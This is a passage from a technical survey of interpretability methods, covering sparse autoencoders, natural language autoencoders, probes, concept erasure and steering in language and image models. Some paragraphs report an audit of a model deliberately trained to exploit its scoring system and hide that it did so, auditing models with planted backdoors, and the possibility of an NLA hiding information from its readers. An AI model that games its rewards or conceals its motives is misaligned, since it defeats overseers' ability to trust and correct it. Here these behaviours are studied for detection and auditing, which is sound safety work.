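Most of these problems are hard to measure in a language model because nobody has the correct list of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid this by making artificial activation vectors. They choose 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, one for each feature. To make a vector, they pick active features at random, 34 on average, and add up their directions. Some features are active much more often than others, and some are correlated. Most belong to hierarchies like one in which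 "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" cannot be active together.

They trained several kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents and matched each latent to the true feature with the most similar direction. Their main score was F1, which is high only if the latent is active on nearly all inputs with the feature and on few others. The best type, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Simple probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974, so the SAEs' inputs did contain the information. (The next section compares SAEs with labelled methods on real models.) BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost equally well. When more latents were allowed to be active, the SAEs missed fewer cases but produced more false positives.

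Good reconstruction did not guarantee good latents. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents but relatively poor reconstructions, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed well but had relatively poor latents. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time by finding the direction that best fits the vector, subtracting its contribution, and repeating with what is left. When the researchers made the features overlap more, these SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents matched the true features less well, because they used the accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction. Stronger correlations between features had a similar but milder effect on SAEs, with slightly lower F1 and better reconstruction, as the rain and umbrella example would suggest.

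Bricken and colleagues had avoided such powerful search methods for a related reason. These methods might recover features that the model cannot extract, since it cannot run such a search itself. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as an MLP block, so the model can probably extract any feature that the encoder can.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, because SAEs fail even though every feature in their data is a direction. SAEs would therefore not work perfectly even if all concepts were linear, though curved concepts may cause further problems in real models. The researchers deliberately gave the SAEs only a quarter as many latents as there were features, because they think SAEs for language models are always too small as well. This makes some mixing almost inevitable. The amount of correlation and the shape of the family trees are guesses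 about real models, so the ranking of methods is more informative than the exact scores.

### Why sparsity is a bet

In the example with three latents, the SAE encoded the vector (1.2, 1.6) as "question" at strength 2. But the model would have produced the same vector by activating "past tense" at 1.2 and "plural" at 1.6. The SAE uses "question" because one active latent is sparser than two. This is likely to be correct only if "past tense" and "plural" rarely occur together.

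The bet on sparsity also affects which directions enter the dictionary. Suppose a model represents red circles by adding a "red" vector and a "circle" vector, each of length one and perpendicular to the other. Representing a red circle with separate latents takes two active latents with a total activation of 2. A single "red circle" latent that points between the two vectors needs an activation of only 1.41. An SAE with enough latents may therefore learn "red circle", "red square" and so on, even though the model keeps color and shape separate. Someone who looked at this dictionary would conclude that the model stores each combination individually, and would expect it to generalize less well than it does.

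More data would not fix either mistake, because the sparser code has the lower loss. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that each SAE design favors concepts whose geometry fits its assumptions. An SAE may therefore miss a concept because of its design rather than because the model lacks the concept.

Sparsity can provably identify the true directions, but only under conditions such as enough data and little overlap. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Component Analysis* that real training often violates these conditions, so several sparse codes may fit equally well and some may capture noise. They propose deriving the method from a theory of what activations contain. Under their assumptions, the vector from which a language model predicts the next token is approximately a weighted sum of the logarithms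 of concept probabilities. A concept that is certainly present has probability 1, whose logarithm is 0, so a zero in this code means "present" rather than "absent". They therefore apply the sparsity penalty to the probabilities instead of the logarithms. Tests on three families of language models, including a comparison on 113 datasets, favored their method over SAEs. The method still relies on sparsity, and the theory assumes that the text leaves almost no doubt about which concepts are present, which is often untrue early in a sentence.

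Another objection is that an SAE's latents depend on its training text as well as on the model. A concept that never appears in that text will not get a latent, however important it is to the model. According to *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, a forum post, a model's true features should be a property of its weights and recognizable without the full dataset. The features of toy models meet this standard because their directions are columns of the weight matrix, but it is unclear whether SAE latents do.

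### Describing activations in words

Even with a perfect dictionary, a person would have to look up and combine hundreds of active latents per token. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic gives this as a motive for a different approach, writing that tools like SAEs have taught researchers a lot but "don't speak for themselves". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced the list of latents with a few short paragraphs of text.

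A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training minimizes

*L* = E ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *h* is the activation vector, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

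Untrained verbalizers wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this step, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance, and further training raised this to 60–80%. The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the two parts could in principle learn to encode information in a way that readers wouldn't understand. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

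An NLA can also produce a direction for a concept. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it", and the NLA's description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended its poem with "mouse" or "house". This supports the description, but the direction doesn't isolate the change from rabbit to mouse, because the rewrite also replaced "carrots" with "cheese" and "habit" with "house".

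The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were more often true. An SAE has less scope for introducing false claims, because it only multiplies, adds and applies a threshold. It also gives each latent a definite direction, whereas nobody can tell which part of a vector led an NLA's verbalizer to mention a concept.

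Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the tools by auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Other researchers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the scoring system rewarded chocolate. AI agents with an NLA could find the underlying motive without seeing the model's training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

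The comparison is not quite even because the NLA began as a copy of the target model. Both tools were trained on general text that did not mention the flaws, but the NLA already had the relevant knowledge in its weights. Its output might therefore have included some knowledge that did not come from the activations. This may not matter to an auditor looking for a hidden motive, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know which concepts a particular activation vector contains.

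NLAs also require a lot of compute. After an initial training stage, the NLA for Gemma 3 27B took another day and a half to train on 16 high-end processors, and describing a single activation vector takes about 500 tokens of text. Running an NLA on every token of a long conversation is therefore impractical, while SAEs and probes use little enough compute for that.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into interpretable components and explaining how they interact. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but much of Lindsey's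 reasoning is about urgency. Newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their output reveals less. Recent incidents of misbehavior have also increased the need to find out what a model was representing when it acted. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are already based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

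## Isolating and steering a chosen concept in a language model

Researchers who already know which concept they want to inspect or control can start from labelled examples instead of searching a dictionary of latents. They run the model on texts with and without the concept and compare the two sets of activation vectors. They can use the differences to build tools that read the concept, add it, erase it or swap it between inputs.

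### Reading and adding a concept

A linear probe uses an activation vector *h* to estimate the probability that a concept is present:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *c*)

Here σ is a curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the vector *w* and the constant *c* until the estimates fit the labels. The difference of means needs no training:

*v* = (average *h* with the concept) − (average *h* without it)

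To steer with *v*, an experimenter replaces the activation vectors at one layer with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

while the model runs, where α sets the strength. Steering with an SAE is almost the same. Experimenters usually fix latent *i* at some value α and add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, which works out as

*h*′ = *h* + (α − *f*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ

where *f*ᵢ is the latent's original activation and *d*ᵢ its direction.

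The probe's vector and the difference of means can point in quite different directions. Suppose a model stores past tense along (1, 0) and plural along (1, 1), each with a strength of 1 if the concept is present and −1 if absent. All four combinations are equally common.

| Text | Activation vector | Readout with (1, −1) | Readout with (1, 0) | After LEACE (see below) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, plural | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | (1, 1) |
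| Past, singular | (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | (−1, −1) |
| Present, plural | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Present, singular | (−2, −1) | −1 | −2 | (−1, −1) |

A well-trained probe for tense uses a multiple of (1, −1), which cancels out the plural direction and separates the two tenses perfectly. The difference of means, (2, 0), is a worse readout because it gives 0 for both a past singular and a present plural. But it is better for steering, because adding it to the present plural gives (2, 1), the vector for the past plural. Adding (1, −1) instead gives (1, 0), which the probe also classifies as past tense but which is halfway between singular and plural.

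The difference of means works this well only because the examples are balanced, so it contains none of the plural direction.

### Erasing a concept

In the example, removing the part of each vector that lies along the probe's direction does not fully erase tense. It leaves (1.5, 1.5), (−0.5, −0.5), (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), in the order of the table. The past-tense vectors still have higher values on average, so a new probe could partly recover the tense.

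LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a method that Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this. For a yes-or-no concept it computes

*h*′ = *h* − *v* · (*v*ᵀ*C*⁻¹(*h* − μ)) / (*v*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*v*)

where *v* is the difference of means, *C* the covariance matrix of the activation vectors and μ their average. The vector *C*⁻¹*v* acts as a probe, so LEACE reads the concept with a probe and subtracts it along the difference of means. As the last column of the table shows, this removes all information about tense and leaves number intact.

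After LEACE, texts with and without the concept have the same average activation vector, so no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than one that always gives the same answer. LEACE also makes the smallest average squared change of any linear edit with this guarantee. In the example, setting the first number to zero would also equalize the averages, but with twice the average squared change.

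LEACE's guarantee covers only linear readouts. Suppose past-tense vectors are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) and present-tense vectors are (0, 1) or (0, −1), all equally often. Both groups average to zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but a few ReLU neurons could tell the tenses apart by the absolute value of the first coordinate. A later MLP block could recover the concept this way and write it back to the residual stream as an ordinary direction. The guarantee also applies only to inputs like those used to compute *v* and *C*.

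LEACE can also damage correlated concepts. Suppose tense and number have perpendicular directions but a correlation of 0.6 in the data. LEACE then has to subtract 0.6 times the tense strength from the number readout, because otherwise a probe could use number to guess the tense. As a result, plurals read 0.4 in the past tense and 1.6 in the present.

### Swapping one attribute and keeping the rest

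Distributed alignment search, a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, looks for the part of an activation vector that controls a concept by swapping it between two inputs. The experimenter runs the model on a base input and a source input, and then changes the base run to

*h*′ = *h*_base + *QQ*ᵀ(*h*_source − *h*_base)

The columns of *Q* are perpendicular vectors of length one that span a subspace. *h*′ takes its component in this subspace from the source and the rest from the base. Gradient descent adjusts *Q* until the model gives the answer it should give if only the chosen concept came from the source.

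RAVEL, a test that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks whether such a swap changes one attribute of an entity without changing the others. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the base prompt is about the country Paris is in and the source prompt is about the country Tokyo is in. After a successful swap of "country", the model answers that Paris is in Japan, but its answers about the city's language and continent do not change.

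RAVEL averages two scores: how often the target attribute changes as intended, and how often the other attributes stay the same. An edit that does nothing scores 0% and 100%, which averages to 50%. Replacing the whole vector would do about as badly, because it changes the other attributes too. Huang and colleagues got their best results on Llama 2 7B with a version of distributed alignment search that also trains the subspace so that editing it leaves the other attributes unchanged.

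The basic method reads and writes with the same vectors, which is a drawback when directions overlap. In the table above, no one-dimensional swap can change a present plural into a past plural using a past singular as the source. The vectors of the original and source texts are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which do not differ along the tense direction. The search may also find a subspace that produces the right answers but that the model does not normally use. Testing *Q* on new entities and prompts reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

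Hoang and colleagues also used RAVEL to select SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, searching for the smallest set that could transfer a city's country. Out of about 65,000 latents, the search selected 2,828 in a Top-K SAE, 3,654 in a Matryoshka SAE and 12,900 in a ReLU SAE. A search like this may include unnecessary latents, but these counts are far above one latent per attribute.

### Simple baselines against SAEs

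*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with labelled methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, the labelled methods learned from 72 responses that included it, written by a language model, paired with 72 ordinary responses from the model under study.

One test was detection, in which each method had to pick out new texts with the concept. Some of the texts without it were deliberately difficult, such as ones that used a related word in a different sense. The other test was steering. The model answered ordinary instructions while an experimenter steered it towards the concept, and a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

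score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but any rating of 0 makes the score 0. A model that mentions baseball in every sentence but never answers the question therefore scores 0.

Prompting the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by finetuning (further training of its weights). Methods based on activations, such as the difference of means, worked best for detection. SAEs were not competitive in either test. The difference of means may have done so well at detection, despite the earlier example, because a probe has to estimate a vector with thousands of entries from only 144 texts, so it can easily fit accidental patterns.

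Wu and colleagues also trained a single vector to both detect and steer a concept, using a method called ReFT-r1. The method detects the concept by taking the dot product of the vector with the model's activations, and steers by adding the same vector to them. They trained the vector both to detect the concept accurately and to produce responses that include it. ReFT-r1 was competitive in tests of detection and steering, so the two do not always need separate vectors.

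AxBench took its concepts from automated descriptions of the SAEs' own latents, so it tests SAEs together with their descriptions. This seems to favor the SAEs in one way, because they should have a latent for every concept. But if a description was wrong, the SAE had to detect and steer a concept that its latent did not represent, while the labelled methods got examples of the concept as described. The test is fair for someone who relies on published descriptions, but it can underestimate the latents themselves.

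Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported its own negative results in March 2025. It tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, including types of request absent from the training examples. Probes on the full activation vector were nearly perfect. Probes that could use only a few SAE latents did clearly worse on unfamiliar requests, and training the SAEs on chat data closed only part of the gap. Probes also did worse on an SAE's reconstruction than on the original vector, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team then made SAE research a lower priority, months before it announced a wider change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

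Anthropic researchers trained classifiers to recognize text about bioweapons. They reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that using latents had advantages in a few situations but added a lot of complexity, and that classifiers trained on the original activations were a strong baseline.

These results are not very surprising, because a probe can use the whole activation vector and is trained on labels for the concept, whereas an SAE has to divide its latents among all the concepts in its training text. The comparisons provide less evidence about how well SAEs serve their original purpose of finding concepts that nobody has labelled.

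### Latents that detect and latents that control

A latent that detects a concept well can still be a bad steering vector. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes two scores to measure the difference. Both start from the tokens that the latent's direction promotes when projected directly onto the model's vocabulary. The **input score** is high if the latent is active on those tokens in the text, and the **output score** is high if increasing the latent makes the model produce them.

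Latents with high output scores were much better for steering than those with high input scores, which had relatively little effect even if they seemed to match the concept. This may be because some latents represent the word the model has just read, while others represent what it is about to write. Arad and colleagues tested only single latents, from the residual stream of Gemma 2 models.

Latents chosen by the texts that activate them are often poor for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested how much choosing latents more carefully improves SAEs' performance on AxBench. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each pair of a latent and a tag, they measured how well the latent's activity predicted the tag. They then removed latents with low output scores, kept the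 50 best pairs, and chose a separate steering strength for each.

With features chosen this way, SAEs came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of finetuning, but were still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. However, they kept only the best matches, while AxBench starts from a fixed list of concepts. Their result therefore shows that SAEs contain some good steering directions, but not that they contain one for every concept a person might pick. Finding these directions also required labels, which gives up part of the advantage of an unsupervised method.

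Even without the output score, their procedure chose latents that influenced their labelled concepts surprisingly well, so some latents that detect a concept can also control it. A latent that closely tracks a topic across whole posts may be better for steering than one described from a few strongly activating snippets.

Steering is also harder when a concept has split into several related latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that selecting the latents with the highest statistical scores was not the best approach across several steering methods and tasks. Latents with directions similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, which suggests including the related latents.

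Hoang and colleagues tested whether a latent has a consistent effect across contexts. They removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. For a good steering vector, these changes should point in roughly the same direction. Few latents had such consistent effects in any of the three types of SAE.

How widely a latent's effects varied depended on its function. Latents tied to fixed information, such as a city's country, often had effects that varied along only a few directions, though rarely just one. Latents involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt had widely scattered effects, as expected, since the word to copy is different each time. Such a latent can have a clear function in the model and still be useless for promoting a particular word.

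### Four concepts at once

AxBench steers one concept at a time. Its scores for instruction following and fluency would show serious damage, but not whether steering towards science also makes a text more positive. Mueller and colleagues tested for this kind of side effect in December 2025.

They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a set of grammar rules, so they knew four things about each sentence:

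- **Voice:** active or passive
- **Tense:** present or past
- **Sentiment:** positive, neutral or negative
- **Domain:** news, science, fantasy or other

One sentence in the active voice and present tense is "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." The researchers could control how often positive sentiment and science occurred together. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, including SSAEs, which learn from the differences between pairs of inputs. They also used labels to train probes.

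The best single latent for each concept matched the labels less well than a probe did, unless the two concepts were very highly correlated in the training data. Probes performed well up to a correlation of about 0.5, then got worse, with a sharp drop from 0.9. The performance of SSAEs stayed steady even when the two concepts always occurred together. This fits the theory behind SSAEs, since they learn from changes.

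The SAEs' DCI scores were high for disentanglement and low for completeness. Most latents responded to only one of the four concepts, but each concept was spread over many latents. Probes generally improved little after the first ten or so latents. These results suggest that steering with a single latent would have a weak effect on the chosen concept and little effect on the others.

Mueller and colleagues then set the best latent for each concept to five times its highest activation in the training data, and added back the SAE's reconstruction error. Probes on the model's final layer measured the effect on all the concepts. Let Δᵢⱼ be the change in the log odds of concept *j* when one steers with the latent for concept *i*. Each value, such as "science" or "past", counts as a separate concept here. They defined

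selectivity of latent *i* = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|

independence of concept *i* = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼᵢ|

where the sums leave out values of the same concept, so "fantasy" does not count against "science". Selectivity is high if a latent affects its own concept much more than unrelated ones. Independence is high if latents for unrelated concepts have little effect on this one. Suppose the science latent raises the log odds of science by 6 and changes those of the seven values of voice, tense and sentiment by a total of 20. Its selectivity is then 6/20 = 0.3. A score of 1 means that the target moves as much as all the unrelated values combined, and there is no upper limit.

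The table gives the average scores when science and positive sentiment were weakly (0.1) and strongly (0.9) correlated in the SAEs' training data.

| SAE | Correlation | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
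| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Every average is below 1, so unrelated values together moved more than the target. Steering with each latent still raised that latent's own concept. For example, steering Gemma towards science after "Once upon a time" produced a story about a girl with a congenital heart defect. The best individual scores were much higher, up to 1.67 for independence and 1.29 for selectivity, so a few concepts did separate fairly well.

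The scoring is somewhat harsher than it looks, because it compares the change in each target with the total change in seven to nine unrelated values. With eight unrelated values, a selectivity of 0.3 means that they move about 40% as much as the target on average. A shift from present to past also counts twice, once for each tense. Still, 40% is a large side effect for a latent that seemed to represent only one concept.

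Stronger correlations in the training data did not consistently lower the scores, so they are probably not the main cause of the low scores. Mueller and colleagues chose latents that detect a concept rather than latents that control it, but this choice does not fully explain the problem either. When they instead chose latents by their estimated influence on the final-layer probes, the effects became larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly.

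### Effects that add up but still spread

The side effects do not appear to come from latents interfering with each other inside the model. Mueller and colleagues steered with two latents separately, added up the changes, and compared the sum with the change from steering with both at once. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an *R*² between 0.98 and 1.00.

The latents can have additive effects without being selective. Suppose the science latent raises the log odds of positive sentiment by 2, and the latent for positive sentiment raises them by 5. If both together raise them by 7, the effects add perfectly, but steering towards science still makes the text more positive. Additivity does allow an experimenter to predict such side effects, and perhaps to cancel them with a second vector.

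The finding is compatible with Hewitt's pair of vectors whose sum steered a model towards an unrelated third task, since additivity can be common and still have exceptions. Hewitt searched for vectors with that property and looked at whole responses, while Mueller and colleagues used latents that were not optimized for it and measured a few concepts with linear probes.

Even if a latent's activation tracks only one concept, steering with that latent can change other concepts too. One reason is that the activation depends on the SAE's encoder vectors, while steering uses the latent's direction, which comes from the decoder. Disentanglement scores like DCI and the MCC use only the activations. In the tense example, a latent with the encoder vector (1, −1) and the direction (1.4, 0.4) would get a perfect disentanglement score, because its activation depends only on tense. But adding one unit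 of its direction raises the tense strength by 1 and the plural strength by 0.4. An SAE could learn such a direction from correlated concepts, as in the example of rain and umbrellas.

Later layers that use one concept to compute another can also cause side effects, as in the earlier two-neuron model, but they cannot be the whole explanation. The SSAEs worked on the final layer, which is also where the probes measured the effects, so there were no later layers in between. Their directions themselves must have overlapped with the probes' readouts of other concepts. (It also means that additivity is close to automatic for the SSAEs, since a linear probe simply adds the contributions of two vectors. For the other SAEs, which worked on a middle layer, it is a real finding.)

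Completeness also matters for steering. If a concept is spread over ten latents, each may represent only one version of it, such as positive words in scientific texts. Raising one latent to five times its normal maximum then exaggerates that version instead of adding a moderate amount of the general concept.

Such extreme activations are also the main weakness of the experiment. The model never produces them on ordinary text, and smaller ones might have cleaner effects. Mueller and colleagues checked on ordinary sentences that each probe recognized its own concept and did no better than chance on the others, but the probes may still be inaccurate after such a large change. The experiment shows that clean latents can have broad effects, but its sentences were simple and covered only four concepts, so it does not show how often this happens in practice.

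### Single neurons as detectors and steering vectors

SAE latents are imperfect steering vectors, and supervised methods need labelled examples. A possible alternative is to steer with the output vectors of the model's own neurons, which requires neither labels nor a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could replace trained tools in several open models. To find neurons for a concept, they used the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions, and the tokens that its output vector promoted according to the J-lens. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons.

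The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

It makes sense that neurons would compare better at steering than at detection, because a neuron such as the "John" one that Shone and Dunlap describe has mixed inputs but a consistent output. Adding its output vector directly avoids the problem of mixed inputs. However, the vector still passes through later layers, so using neurons does not by itself prevent the kind of side effects that Mueller and colleagues found.

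Neurons also make it easier to compare two versions of a model, because finetuning changes the neurons' weights but keeps the same neurons, whereas an SAE trained on the original model might lack a latent for something that finetuning introduced. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. The finetuned models had been deliberately trained to have hidden behaviors, including backdoors, which appear only when the input contains a trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find those behaviors.

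They also examined public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the forgetting that generalized seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor. A model can therefore fail questions about a topic while its weights still contain the facts, just as a concept can remain after LEACE in a form that linear probes can't detect.

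## Finding and editing concepts in image generators

Editing a portrait to make the person look older can also add glasses. This kind of entanglement could arise in more places in an image generator than in a language model, because a separate text encoder processes the prompt, each activation vector corresponds to a location in the image, and the denoising network runs again at every timestep.

| Where age and glasses could mix | How | How to check |
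|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | The vectors for "old person" already contain some of "glasses" | Remove that part and generate the image again |
| Cross-attention | Places around the eyes draw on a word that should affect only skin and hair | Look at the attention weights there |
| Denoiser activations | The age and glasses directions overlap, or later layers use age to decide about glasses | Edit the activations and leave the prompt alone |
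| Timesteps | The edit starts while the network can still add new objects | Start the edit later |

Errors in cross-attention are easiest to see with colors. For the prompt "a red hat and a blue scarf", the places where the scarf is forming should give weight to "blue" and "scarf". If they also give weight to "red", the scarf can come out red, even if the model represents both colors well. The text encoder can cause the same error because it moves information between words, so its vector for "scarf" may contain information from "red".

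In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) separated concepts in the text encoder's output for Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion transformer. They wrote about 1,500 prompts from a list of concepts, such as "blond hair" and "on horseback". They gave each concept its own ten numbers, which were the same in every prompt with that concept and zero in all others. They trained these numbers together with a decoder that reconstructed the text encoder's output from them. Replacing the numbers for brown hair with those for blond hair changed the hair color in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, even when the training prompts did not contain that combination of concepts. Other parts of the image sometimes changed too.

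They admit hair color may be an easy case. Unwanted glasses are a harder case because they aren't in the prompt. If the denoiser has learned to associate old age with glasses, it can draw them even when the text vectors contain only age.

### Directions in the innermost layer

In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) edited concepts by changing the activations at the narrowest point of a U-Net. They call the space of these activations *h*-space. In one model that generates 256-by-256-pixel images of faces, it is an 8-by-8 grid with 512 numbers at each position. They report that moving in a given direction in *h*-space has much the same effect on different images and at different timesteps, that moving further strengthens the effect, and that adding directions together combines their effects.

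Their method depends on how the program gets from one timestep to the next. In a common version of the process, with *e* as the network's noise estimate,

*x̂*₀ = (*x*ₜ − √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *e*) / √*a*ₜ

*x*ₜ₋₁ = √*a*ₜ₋₁ · *x̂*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ₋₁) · *e*

The first line estimates the finished image, and the second adds back the right amount of noise for the next timestep. Suppose *a*ₜ = 0.50 and *a*ₜ₋₁ = 0.52. If an edit changes *e* by δ, the image term changes by −0.72δ and the noise term by +0.69δ, so the two changes nearly cancel. Kwon and colleagues avoid this by using the edited activations only for the image term.

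This takes two runs of the network per timestep, one with the edit and one without. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) reports that editing both terms also works and takes only one run, but the effect is weaker. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that Kwon and colleagues edit only during an early interval of timesteps, because the model generates high-level content then.

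Haas and colleagues studied the case of age and glasses directly. Their model learned from photographs of celebrities and takes no prompt, so neither a text encoder nor cross-attention can be to blame. They used a classifier to find generated faces that clearly had or lacked an attribute, and computed the difference of means. To disentangle direction *v*₁ from direction *v*₂, they removed the overlap:

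*v*₁ − (*v*₁·*v*₂ / *v*₂·*v*₂) *v*₂

They measured the effects with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The table shows how much CLIP's scores changed, averaged over ten rounds of 100 faces.

| Edit | Change in glasses | Change in age | Change in gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, original direction | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Glasses, overlaps removed | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
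| Age, original direction | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Age, overlaps removed | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

The original glasses direction changed age more than it changed glasses. Removing its overlap with the age direction eliminated most of this effect. The choice of examples is a likely reason for the overlap. If the faces with glasses are older on average than those without, the difference between the two groups' means includes age. But removing the overlap hardly changed the side effect that matters for our portrait, in which editing age also changes glasses.

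Later layers may use age to determine whether to draw glasses. The age edit would then add glasses even if the two directions were perpendicular, as in the earlier two-neuron model where a later layer used A to compute B. Alternatively, CLIP may associate old faces with glasses and raise its glasses score even when the picture has none. Counting the glasses by hand would settle which explanation is right. Removing overlaps can also increase an edit's side effects. The glasses edit changed the score for wearing a hat by 0.14 before the removal and by 0.36 after it.

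The innermost layer controls only part of the image. When Haas and colleagues swapped its activations between two faces, the genders swapped but the backgrounds stayed the same, presumably because the U-Net's shortcuts carry the background around this layer. They also found directions without labels by computing the main directions of variation among many generated faces, and several corresponded to pose, smile, gender and age. The same approach gave less interpretable directions for churches and bedrooms, which vary more in layout than aligned portraits do.

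Researchers still use this layer. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses it to transfer painters' styles, and reports that the activations for different artists stayed in separate clusters at every noise level tested.

### Concept Sliders

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, change the denoiser's weights instead of its activations. They add a small correction to a weight matrix *W*₀:

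*W* = *W*₀ + α*BA*

*B* and *A* are thin matrices, so their product can change the layer's output along only a few directions. This is the LoRA method mentioned earlier. After training, the user moves the slider by changing α, and a negative α reverses the edit.

To train a slider for age, one needs a neutral prompt *c* ("person") and two opposite ones, *c*₊ ("old person") and *c*₋ ("young person"). Let *e*(*c*) be the original network's noise estimate for prompt *c*. Training brings the corrected network's estimate for the neutral prompt close to

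*e*(*c*) + η (*e*(*c*₊) − *e*(*c*₋))

where η sets the strength. The difference in brackets contains everything that the model associates with age. If it draws glasses on 60% of old people and 20% of young ones, the slider will learn to add some glasses too.

Gandikota and colleagues therefore use several pairs of prompts, each of which holds another attribute *p* fixed:

*e*(*c*) + η Σₚ (*e*(*c*₊, *p*) − *e*(*c*₋, *p*))

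To separate age from glasses, one pair would be "old person with glasses" and "young person with glasses", and the other would be "old person without glasses" and "young person without glasses". The prompts in each pair match on glasses, so the effect of glasses mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This is like balancing the examples for a difference of means, except that the model supplies the examples.

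They tested an age slider on 2,500 images from Stable Diffusion XL and counted how often a person's race or gender changed. They also used LPIPS, which compares two images through the features of a vision network and gives a higher score the more different they look.

| Method | Race or gender changed | LPIPS | Change in CLIP score for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Slider | 10% | 0.06 | 3.93 |
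| Slider without the paired prompts | 36% | 0.17 | 3.39 |
| Slider without the limit to thin matrices | 19% | 0.23 | 3.18 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt (edits cross-attention) | 33% | 0.15 | 1.10 |
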